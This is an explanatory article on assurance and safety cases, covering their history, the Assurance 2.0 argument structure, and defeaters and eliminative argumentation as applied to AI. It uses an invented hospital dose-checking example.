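# Assurance 2.0, defeaters and the dependability approach to assuring AI systems

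## What is an assurance case, and why apply one to AI?

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. British law requires nuclear site operators to produce one, and the practice has spread to offshore oil, railways, military aircraft and cars. Since 2024, some companies that build the most capable AI models and a government institute that studies those models have also taken up the idea.

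Assurance cases are part of the engineering of dependable systems. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard that defines the field's terms, describes dependability as the "ability to perform as and when required". This includes availability, reliability and ease of maintenance, but safety and security only "in some cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have done much to bring these methods to AI, use the term more broadly in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) to cover safety, security, reliability and other such properties. The broader meaning suits AI because most of the worry about it concerns safety and security.

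### Claim, evidence and argument in a kettle

Take an electric kettle. A maker who wants to call it safe must first turn that into a claim. In the standard's vocabulary a claim is a statement, true or false, that some property stays within stated limits, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "This kettle is safe" doesn't qualify. Something like this does: "In ordinary kitchen use over five years, with the lid closed, this kettle fails to switch itself off after boiling no more than once in 100,000 boils." (The figures are invented.)

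Evidence is the data that the argument refers to. The standard mentions tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The kettle's maker might have records from fifty kettles that boiled round the clock on a bench, an inspection report on the switch, and the repair history of an earlier model.

None of this yet gives a reason to believe the claim, because the fifty kettles on the bench are not the one in the shop. The argument is the reasoning that connects the bench results to the kettles in the shop. Steam from the boiling water heats a strip made of two bonded metals, which bends and opens the switch. The kettles in the shop have the same strip and come off the same production line. Boiling on the bench wears the strip about as fast as boiling in a kitchen. Each of these statements is a further claim that a critic can challenge. For example, a critic could object that steam escapes before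 reaching the strip if the lid is open, which is why the claim includes a condition about the lid.

The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A kettle might be perfectly safe but have no assurance because nobody has examined it. A thick file of test reports might also make a buyer confident without justifying that confidence.

The standard defines an assurance case strictly. The document must be auditable, so that somebody else can check it, and it must give a "convincing and sound argument" for its claim. "Sound" is meant in the logician's sense, that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. Read literally, the definition excludes any safety case with a false premise, but in practice people use the term for good and bad cases alike.

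Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to act). They welcome work that makes AI more reliable but don't count it as assurance, which requires a justified upper limit on how often the system fails. For example, a company that reports half as many harmful answers from this year's model as from last year's has reported an improvement but hasn't yet provided such a limit.

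### Where safety cases came from

Accounts of when safety cases began differ by more than twenty years. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the UK formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965. That was the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, to which *Regulatory reform*, an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, traces the concept. Condition 23 of a nuclear operator's licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors. ONR explains in a companion guide that these licences are granted under the 1965 Act.

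The 1965 date refers to a licensing law for one industry, which doesn't imply that anyone was writing documents of the modern kind at the time. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the "structured safety case" to the 1970s. It introduced the requirement that the author explain how the design, together with the checks and tests made during development, kept the system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to structure the argument itself and draw it as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) both date from that decade and are still in use.

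Other accounts start with Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform destroyed by fire on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, described how the government was turning Cullen's recommendations into the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations. Piper Alpha therefore marks the point at which regulation brought the safety case to a second dangerous industry. Barrell credits an earlier disaster, the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough, with reshaping the British approach to major hazards on land. Risktec adds the Seveso accident of 1976 and the European legislation that followed. Barrell commented that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government look at the gaps in their rules.

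These regimes leave a great deal to the operator. ONR prescribe no format for a safety case, but they expect the operator to argue that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and to lay out a "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence". According to the guide, the case is mainly meant to give the operator the information it needs to run the plant safely, rather than to persuade the inspector, and the people directly responsible for safety should own it.

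### Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), and later went over its findings for an audience of nuclear engineers. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking on to a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Design choices going back to the 1960s had put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees, and leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody.

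The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review reprinted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer wrote it without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had been neither closed off nor properly mitigated.

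Despite so much work, the people preparing the case missed a fuel pipe next to a heat source. According to the Review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. They had already reached their conclusion and treated the case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and a habit of treating trivial hazards like catastrophic ones. The shortcoming most damaging to the idea of a safety case is what he calls "self-fulfilling prophesies", where authors argue that the aircraft is safe when they should be asking what might make it unsafe. He calls the resulting culture "paper safety". He points out that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints outside the armed forces, at his later inquiry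 into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Diagrams don't solve the problem either. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts yards long, and he warned that complexity gives false comfort.

The Nimrod loss is weaker evidence against safety cases in general than it may look. The Review held that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. That judgement was made in hindsight about one aircraft and cannot be tested. Still, it explains why Haddon-Cave, despite his severe criticism, went on calling safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep them, write them in-house and make them much shorter. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The new name was not generally accepted,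 and Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry, among others, reviewed the risk case and rejected it.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. They think writing a safety case naturally encourages this bias, because the writer sets out to argue for the system. Independent reviewers help, but they usually check the work only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. In the 2020 paper, they propose requiring writers to search for "defeaters", meaning reasons why the case might be wrong, and to record and answer each one in the case itself. This is a large part of what they call Assurance 2.0. Recording doubts can become a box-ticking exercise too, since a team that already thinks its aircraft is safe can write down weak doubts and dismiss them.

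### Two groups with one name for the job

Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and at Adelard, a London safety assurance firm. Rushby is at SRI International, a research institute in California. With colleagues, they have developed Assurance 2.0 since the 2020 paper, which they subtitled a manifesto. They started from the concern, as much commercial as technical, that developers see assurance as a brake on innovation and an expensive extra that comes after the real work. They proposed, counterintuitively by their own admission, to make assurance more rigorous and begin it earlier, so that it could guide the design. Their later report on AI, written for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and revised in June 2025, applies the older engineering tradition to machine learning.

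The other group came to safety cases from AI. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York trace its literature to two 2024 papers, one by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and one by Marie Buhl and colleagues. In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda of its own. Its researchers then published "sketches" and "templates" that outline possible safety cases for advanced models. The developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to this work when they added safety cases to their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

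The York researchers argue that the newcomers have adopted the name but left out much of the method. They write from within the older tradition, so they represent one side, but one of their points holds whichever side one takes. The papers on AI justify the use of safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record supports an AI safety case only if the case uses the techniques that produced the record.

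### What a large language model is, and why it is a hard case

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, adjusts each setting, using an enormous quantity of text, until the program is good at predicting the next word or word fragment. Further training turns the predictor into something that can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Feakins and colleagues use a 2023 British government paper's definition of these as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, so a safety case for frontier AI always concerns something new.

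The kettle's maker could open it up, point to the metal strip and explain why it bends. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that where harm must be very rare, testing alone can't provide enough confidence, and engineers also need to understand thoroughly how the critical parts work inside. They think such understanding is currently out of reach for machine learning, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. The kettle also had few uses, whereas people use language models for tasks that used to need human language and judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby expect failures of these models to affect personal wellbeing, relationships and society at large, as well as physical safety. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard doesn't cover the assurance of services that somebody runs on a continuing basis, which is how most people use language models.

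Organisations still have a practical reason to try assurance cases for AI, because they are already building it into other systems. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that whoever is responsible for the safety of those systems will have to justify it to themselves and to a regulator. The question is whether the tools that engineers developed for reactors and aircraft can justify confidence in a large language model.

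## How is an argument built in Assurance 2.0?

An argument in Assurance 2.0 is a tree. The main claim is at the top, and each step down replaces a claim with simpler subclaims, until evidence can support them. In many older cases, authors could use any kind of step they found persuasive. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, studied how real cases were structured and derived a set of standard steps, or blocks. Assurance 2.0 allows five: concretion, calculation (or proof), decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, argue that free choice bewilders authors, and that a few fixed steps make a case more systematic and predictable.

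A block usually also has a side-claim, which states the condition under which the subclaims establish the claim above them. Much of the work of writing a case goes into these conditions.

### The five blocks in a hospital case

This example and its figures are invented. A hospital uses a language model to draft the list of medicines that each patient takes home. The model reads the patient's notes and proposes drugs and doses. A conventional program, without machine learning, then checks each dose. It looks up the drug in the hospital's dosing table, works out the permitted range from the patient's weight and kidney function, and blocks any dose outside that range, which a pharmacist must then deal with. The hospital wants to claim that the system keeps the model's dangerous doses off the lists that patients take home.

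"Dangerous" is vague, so the argument starts with a concretion, which replaces a claim with a more precise one. The precise claim is that, on the adult wards, at most one in 100,000 of the doses the model drafts is outside the correct range for the patient and still reaches the list. The side-claim is that the hospital's clinicians use "dangerous dose" to mean a dose outside the correct range. The side-claim stops an author from quietly replacing the claim people care about with one that is easier to support. If the hospital had started from "the system is safe", the side-claim would have been false, because a list can also harm a patient by leaving out a drug, and the program doesn't look for missing drugs.

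A wrong dose reaches the patient only if the model drafts it and the program lets it through. The next block is therefore a calculation, which works out the figure in a claim from figures in its subclaims. One subclaim is that the model drafts an out-of-range dose at most once in 100, and the other is that the program would let an error through on at most one dose in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one in 100,000.

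Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the program is no more likely to fail on doses that the model gets wrong than on any others. This condition becomes the side-claim. Without it, an author can multiply the rates without checking whether the failures are related. Suppose a nurse records a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 60. The model drafts too large a dose, and the program approves it because it uses the same record. The side-claim gives the hospital a chance to notice this problem before anyone is hurt. The hospital could have the program use a second weight, measured at discharge and not given to the model. The rest of the example assumes that the hospital made this change.

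Decomposition divides a claim over a list, such as components, hazards or periods of time. The claim about the program divides according to how an error could get past it. One subclaim is that the program blocks every dose outside the range it calculates. The other is that mistakes in the table or the measurements make this range wrong for at most one dose in 1,000. The side-claim is that an error can't get past the program in any other way. Decompositions tend to fail when someone leaves an item off the list. If a doctor can print the draft before the program checks it, both subclaims can be true while the original claim is false.

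Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that is equivalent in the relevant respect, or replaces one property with another that guarantees it. Nobody can observe everything the program will do on the wards, but engineers can prove things about its source code. The hospital can therefore support its claim about the running program with the claim that a proof tool established that the source code always meets its written specification. The side-claim is that the wards run a program built from that code, that the specification states the blocking rule correctly, and that the tool is trustworthy. It guards against applying a proof about one object to a different one, as would happen if the supplier updated the program after the proof.

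Evidence incorporation ends a branch by connecting a claim to observed evidence, in this case the proof tool's report. Its side-claim is about the source of the evidence, namely that the report is genuine and complete and covers the version of the code named in the claim. The claim should state only what the report shows, since the usual mistake here is to read an interpretation into the data.

### What the evidence is and what it means

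Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. An evidence incorporation block first establishes a measured claim about what the evidence is. A substitution block above it then derives a useful claim about what the evidence means.

To find out how often the model goes wrong, the hospital has it draft one dose for each of 5,000 past patients from their notes, and asks pharmacists to check the drafts. The measured claim is that pharmacists found 20 out-of-range doses among the 5,000 drafts. The useful claim is that, on the adult wards, the model drafts an out-of-range dose at most once in 100. Because the useful claim is about future patients, the substitution needs a side-claim that the past patients are enough like the future ones and that the model will stay the same.

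*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses a story from the Second World War to show the value of separating the two claims. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. The damaged planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The correct measured claim is that the fuselage is where a plane can take the most damage and survive, not that the fuselage most needs armour. Planes hit badly in the engines had not come back to be counted, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

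The wording of a measured claim can also hide a problem. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case based on random testing, where the measured claim is at first "Passed N tests". They point out that this could also be true of an unreliable system, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. They change the claim to N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures observed.

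Here is the whole hospital case, with the letters A to D standing for the four claims in the middle of the tree.

| Block | Claim | What supports it | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | The system keeps the model's dangerous doses off patients' lists | At most 1 in 100,000 drafted doses is out of range and reaches the list | "Out of range" is what clinicians mean by "dangerous" |
| Calculation | At most 1 in 100,000 drafted doses is out of range and reaches the list | A: the model drafts an out-of-range dose at most once in 100. B: the program would let an error through on at most 1 dose in 1,000 | The program is no more likely to fail where the model is wrong |
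| Decomposition | B | C: the program blocks every dose outside its calculated range. D: that range is wrong for at most 1 dose in 1,000 | There is no other way through |
| Substitution | A | Pharmacists found 20 out-of-range doses in 5,000 drafts | Past patients are enough like future ones, and the model stays the same |
| Substitution | C | A proof tool established that the source code meets its specification | The wards run that code, the specification is right and the tool is trustworthy |
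| Substitution | D | Pharmacists recalculated 10,000 ranges by hand and found 2 wrong | The table and the way staff measure patients stay as they were in the audit |
| Evidence incorporation (three times) | Each of the three measured claims above | The test report, the proof report and the audit report | Each report is genuine, competent and about the right version |

The case is unfinished because nothing yet supports the side-claims. In Assurance 2.0, an author can give a side-claim its own argument and evidence, or explicitly mark it as an assumption. For example, an inspection of the ward's computers might support the side-claim that there is no other way through.

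### Why the subclaims and side-claim should entail the claim

A step is deductive if the claim above must be true whenever the claims below it are true. It is inductive if the claims below only make the claim above more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps between claims to be deductive. They write the requirement as a formula, in which the arrow means "implies":

side-claim → (all subclaims → parent claim)

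This is equivalent to:

(side-claim and all subclaims) → parent claim

Logically, a side-claim is just another subclaim. Authors keep it separate because it is about whether the argument step is justified, while the other subclaims are about the system.

Bloomfield and Rushby justify this strictness by arguing that an inductive step always has something missing. If the subclaims strongly suggest the parent claim without implying it, either the step is a fallacy or some further condition would complete it, and that condition could conceal a safety flaw. In the hospital's decomposition, the missing condition was that nobody can print a draft before the check.

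When an author suspects a gap in a step but can't say what it is, they can mark the step as inductive, attach a defeater (a recorded doubt) to it, or add an unsupported subclaim that reads "something missing here". Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater or the subclaim because these show where the doubt is. They expect many such gaps while a system is under development. In a finished case a gap is an exception, and the author has to turn it into a justified assumption or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Their rule, stated in 2020, is that steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

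The conclusion of an assurance case is still only plausible, because its premises are plausible rather than proven. This style of reasoning is called natural language deductivism. Govier coined the term as a pejorative, believing that deductive standards misrepresent how people ordinarily argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted it anyway because an assurance case has a narrower purpose than a debate. The uncertainty enters at the bottom of the tree, where someone must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a set of technical notes from 2020, introduces an "evidential threshold" for this decision. Once the evidence for a claim passes the threshold, the case's author may reason deductively from that claim.

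### Theories

Some steps in an argument need far more justification than fits in a box in a diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. Holloway argues that Tim is a safe driver because he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation as a driver, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. The father might reasonably ask why these four points matter most and whether they are enough. A proper answer would involve statistics on young men's driving, and including them all would overwhelm the argument.

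Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write up that material separately as a theory. A theory is a reusable account of why certain evidence supports a certain kind of claim, and it has its own justification. Jon's case would then refer to the theory, with side-claims that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim.

A theory can include a template, which is a piece of argument with blanks for details such as the system's name. The template comes with side-claims, some of which are preconditions that an author must meet before using the theory. If reviewers have already approved the theory, they needn't go through its internal reasoning again and can concentrate on whether the author chose a suitable theory and applied it properly. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a good case to consist mostly of such theories, with a little argument connecting them. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*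 (2024), they say that standards bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines.

The hospital could use two existing theories with little change, one about formal proof of programs and one about estimating an error rate from a random sample. The second covers how to draw the sample and how to turn 20 errors in 5,000 into an upper limit on the error rate, but not whether next year's patients will be like last year's. For that, the hospital would need a theory of how this kind of model behaves when its inputs change.

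### Validity, soundness and indefeasibility

A finished argument must first be valid, meaning that the top claim follows if all the premises are true. Because the blocks are so simple, checking validity mostly means checking the shape of the tree. There must be one top claim, everything must connect to it, and every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or an openly accepted doubt. Clarissa/ASCE, the toolset that supports Assurance 2.0, enforces much of this automatically.

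Soundness also requires true premises. Software can't judge these, so people have to read the written justification for every step and decide whether it holds. They also have to judge whether the evidence carries enough weight, for which Bloomfield and Rushby suggest confirmation measures, which measure how strongly evidence favours a claim over its negation. In Clarissa/ASCE, every step counts as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. This saves effort and makes objectors give reasons, but it also means that a step nobody has read looks the same as one that has been checked.

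People can't know for certain that the premises are true, so Assurance 2.0 requires indefeasible soundness instead. A judgement is indefeasible if, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "no credible new information would change" it. The people making the case may leave some doubts in place if they know about them, have examined them and are confident that they wouldn't alter the decision. The hospital might accept that its kidney tests are slightly inaccurate after working out that the error hardly changes the permitted range. But if nobody had considered how often the supplier updates the model, the case would fail this standard even if the supplier never updated it.

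Indefeasibility also serves as a stopping rule. Authors and reviewers have finished when they are confident that no further credible objection could overturn the decision. This is a demanding standard, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, and applying it depends on the imagination of the people looking for objections.

### Checking the meaning of a case by machine

Claims are written in ordinary language, so a tool that checks only the shape of the tree can't detect contradictions between them. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, tried to automate part of the check for such contradictions.

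Authors first break each claim into an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the ArduCopter software, the property is fitness for purpose, and the environment is the one intended for the software. A plug-in then translates the whole case into answer set programming, in which a program called a solver works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. Evidence becomes facts, the argument steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query. If the solver can't derive the top claim, the user can run the negated query to get an explanation, which includes any unresolved defeaters.

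The team defined six kinds of check:

- whether the top claim follows with no unresolved defeaters
- whether the author has applied each theory correctly
- whether any claims conflict, as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" do
- whether each claim has all the kinds of support that it needs
- whether every object of a given type has a required property
- whether the theories in the case are compatible with one another

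They demonstrated these on an assurance case for surveillance missions flown by ArduCopter, an open-source drone. One rule required every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the solver flagged the security assessment as incomplete. Another required the software to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous (roughly, to do no harm). In an example where this check failed, the solver identified innocuousness as the missing property.

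These checks find only the problems that somebody has written a rule for. People also have to label the claims, although the team has added a language model that suggests labels, with limited success so far. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases in aviation and nuclear power, but they don't say how many real mistakes the method finds or misses. In the hospital case, a solver with a suitable rule could detect that the evidence came from the adult wards while the claim mentioned children, but it couldn't determine whether the 5,000 past patients were similar enough to future ones.

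### Does a deductive form only move the doubt?

The program in the hospital case comes with a proof that covers every dose it could check, but the hospital knows about the model only from samples. Finding 20 bad doses in 5,000 establishes nothing certain about the next patient. The step from the measured claim to the useful claim is deductive only because the side-claim says that future patients will be enough like past ones. A critic can therefore object that the leap from sample to future is as big as ever and has merely moved into the side-claim. Any argument can be made deductive in the same way. Someone who wants to infer that a kettle is safe because it is blue need only add the side-claim that all blue kettles are safe.

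Rushby (2017) had already conceded part of this in a set of slides, writing that an assurance case can't be expected to prove its claim and that the overall argument is inductive, because the world is uncertain and people's knowledge of it may be flawed. The later work is consistent with this, since it confines the uncertainty to the evidence and the assumptions. But for a learned model, whose inner workings are opaque, that leaves a great deal of uncertainty in both.

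*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the same kind of side-claim in an example. The evidence is a successful test of an emergency protocol for taking down dangerous systems, and the side-claim is that the testing is representative of real-world conditions. The paper calls the step inductive even with this side-claim.

Another difficulty is that many side-claims are simplifications. If the hospital wrote that future patients will be just like past ones, this would be false, and a sound argument can't have a false premise. *Understanding* (2026) relates Assurance 2.0 to the work of the philosopher Elgin, who calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". It proposes that side-claims and assessments of confidence can justify them, but says that cases could mark them more explicitly. The hospital can avoid the problem by claiming less. Its test found one bad dose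 in 250, so it needs only the side-claim that patients won't change enough to push the rate above one in 100.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the main objection by arguing that doubts have "nowhere to hide" in a deductive argument. A reviewer who reads the hospital's side-claim can ask whether the wards have started to take patients from a kidney unit, whether doctors now prescribe a drug that doesn't appear in the old notes, or whether the supplier has updated the model. The hospital can collect evidence on each question. A reviewer would reject the claim about blue kettles at the first question. If the hospital had written only that it tested the model on 5,000 patients, reviewers would have had to work out the assumption for themselves.

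This answer seems right, but writing down where the doubt lies doesn't reduce it. If the hospital can't support the side-claim, its case depends on an unsupported assumption, and nobody should trust the top claim more than they trust that assumption. Authors also have to write the side-claims, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often leaves them out "for conciseness", while noting that a real application would need them. With a learned model, most of the doubt may lie in the part left out.

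In practice, the objection matters more when the case requires the model to be more reliable. The hospital needs the model to be right only 99 times in 100, because the program stops nearly all of its errors. Without the program, the side-claim about patients would have to support an error rate of one in 100,000, and even a small difference between past and future patients could make that figure wrong.

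## What are defeaters, and how does eliminative argumentation use them?

The hospital has written down the conditions its case depends on, but nobody has yet tried to show that any of them is false. Assurance 2.0 requires the team to do this by recording doubts, called defeaters. The team must then refute each defeater, change the case or the system, or openly accept the doubt.

### Three kinds of defeater

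The term "defeater" comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who began publishing on defeasible reasoning in 1967. Reasoning is defeasible when further information could make a sensible person withdraw the conclusion. An emergency doctor reasons this way when revising a diagnosis as test results arrive. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the argument fails to support the conclusion, which may still be true.

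John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, brought these ideas to assurance and added the undermining defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence. Their 2013 paper, *Eliminative Induction*, illustrates all three types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion is false, so the defeater is rebutting. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false, so the defeater is undermining. If Tweety is a chick of a species that flies, the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain, so the defeater is undercutting.

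In the hospital, a rebutting defeater would be a month in which dangerous doses reached patients' lists far more often than the claim allows. An undermining defeater would be that the test report came from an older version of the model. An undercutting defeater would be that the pharmacists checked the drafts in a hurry, so the 20 bad doses they found are weak evidence of how many there were.

### Eliminative argumentation

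In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that scientists should establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. He had a low opinion of simply listing cases that agree with it. The NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) gives the example of Karl von Frisch, who wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart. He put sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. They might have recognised the food by its smell or shape, and repeating the same experiment would not have ruled out smell, so he varied those as well.

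Goodenough and his co-authors applied this to engineering. In their view, a claim is justified only as far as someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it, and a successful test does not support the claim until one knows which doubt it removes. An argument that justifies a claim by eliminating doubts is called an eliminative argument. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as the "absence of doubt".

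They work through part of a case for a medical device whose users type in its settings. The claim is that the markings on the keypad are unambiguous. Two things would count against it: a design review that found an ambiguity, or logs of users pressing the wrong key because of the markings. The review found none and the logs show no such errors. An ordinary safety case might stop there, but Goodenough and colleagues ask what could be wrong with this evidence and with the conclusions drawn from it. They list six doubts:

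- the reviewers looked at a design that is no longer current
- the review process was deficient
- the logs are inaccurate
- there were too few trials to meet every situation that could expose an ambiguity
- the users in the trials were atypical
- the conditions of use were atypical

In their example, the team has dealt with the first four doubts. The diagram, called a confidence map, shows the doubts about the users and the conditions as still open.

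Companies have used the method on real products. BlackBerry QNX certified its operating system several times between 2010 and 2016 with more conventional cases, then switched to eliminative argumentation for its 2018 certification. The company reports that doubting both the evidence and the structure of the argument seems to make a case more honest. Because this is a company's account of its own success, it is weak evidence that the method finds more flaws than the alternatives.

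### Exploratory and exact defeaters

The preferred argument in Assurance 2.0 is a positive one, which aims to show that the system is safe. An eliminative argument starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and aims to refute it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) accommodates both kinds of argument by distinguishing two uses of a defeater.

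An exploratory defeater works like a critical comment. An author can attach it to any part of the case, and its wording can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". An exact defeater is a step in the argument that states the negation of a claim, so refuting the defeater establishes the claim. For example, an electrician who has installed a light can attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the claim "the light is OK", and then rule out each way the light could be faulty.

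Bloomfield and colleagues work out how a defeater affects the rest of the case by giving every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported.

| What the team has found about the defeater | Effect of an exploratory defeater | Effect of an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It is false | The case stands as if nobody had raised it | The claim is true |
| Nobody has settled it | The claim is unsupported | The claim is unsupported |
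| It is true | The claim is unsupported | The claim is false |

A true exploratory defeater may only remove the reason for believing the claim, without making the claim false. Even if the pharmacists did hurry, the model may still be accurate enough. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, the Clarissa/ASCE toolset didn't yet support reasoning that involves false claims.

Positive arguments usually join their subclaims with "and", while negative ones usually use "or". For example, the light works only if the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, and it is faulty if any of them is.

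An eliminative argument still has to show that its list is complete. If there is a fourth possible fault, refuting the other three doesn't show that the light works. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that, in general, the falsity of the subclaims doesn't make the parent claim false. It does so only if the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim, so that the parent can't be true in any other way. Both styles of argument therefore need a complete list, and the choice between them depends mainly on which one makes people search harder for missing items.

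### Two doubts in the hospital

Bloomfield and colleagues use the word "doubt" for a defeater that nobody has investigated. Attaching a doubt is enough to make the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, unsupported. The team can't close the case until it has dealt with the doubt. The investigation becomes a small argument with its own evidence, called a subcase, which is attached to the defeater.

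Suppose a pharmacist on the project worries that her colleagues overlooked bad doses when they checked the 5,000 drafts. They found 20, and the claim that at most one in 100 drafts has a bad dose allows 50. (These details are invented, like the rest of the hospital example.) She attaches a defeater to the step from the test result to this claim: "The pharmacists missed so many bad doses that there may have been more than 50." This is an undercutting defeater because it challenges that step without disputing that they found 20.

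The hospital investigates by slipping 100 wrong doses into a new batch of drafts without telling the pharmacists, who catch 96. The original 5,000 could have contained more than 50 wrong doses only if the pharmacists had missed about three in every five. The hospital concludes that the defeater is false.

A colleague then objects that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. This second defeater targets the refutation of the first, and if it held, the original doubt would be open again. The hospital answers that it copied the planted doses from incident reports, so each was an error that staff had once overlooked. The objection fails, so the refutation stands and the claim about the model is as well supported as before.

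Defeaters can continue like this for several levels. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against exchanges in which one person writes "the claim is false" and the next writes "no, it isn't", which achieve nothing. Each new defeater should raise a different concern, usually about a particular claim in the subcase above it, as the colleague's did.

An engineer raises the other doubt, about the side-claim that the program is no more likely to fail where the model is wrong. The program has its own weight measurement, but she asks whether it shares anything else with the model. Both use the latest kidney test in the patient's notes, so she attaches a defeater to the side-claim: "An outdated kidney test causes the model and the program to err together."

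This takes little work to investigate. The hospital runs the 20 bad drafts through the program, which blocks 19 and passes one. That patient's notes had an old kidney test result, but the pharmacists had looked up a newer one in the laboratory's records. One dose in 5,000 is 20 in 100,000, twenty times the limit in the hospital's claim.

A single dose is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but it is enough to sustain the defeater. The assumption that the two kinds of error fall on different patients failed, although the evidence for both subclaims is as good as it was.

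The hospital has to change the system. The program now gets kidney results directly from the laboratory and blocks any dose for a patient whose last test is more than two days old. This change reopens other parts of the case. The proof tool's report is about the old code, so the hospital must run the proof again and repeat the audit of the ranges. Only then can the team argue that the defeater is false of the new system and close it.

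A team can also accept a doubt without refuting it, as the hospital did with the slight inaccuracy of its kidney tests. The tool then treats the defeater as false when it checks whether the case is complete, so only the team's written reasons justify accepting the remaining risk as small enough.

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep refuted defeaters in the file as commentary, because later engineers and reviewers are likely to have the same doubts. People disagree about whether reviewers should see them. Bloomfield's team quotes a colleague, Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", and the tool can hide the defeaters from reviewers who want to form their own view first. In the hospital, hiding the defeater about kidney tests would also hide the reason for the two-day rule, so somebody might later remove the rule as a nuisance.

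### Counter-cases

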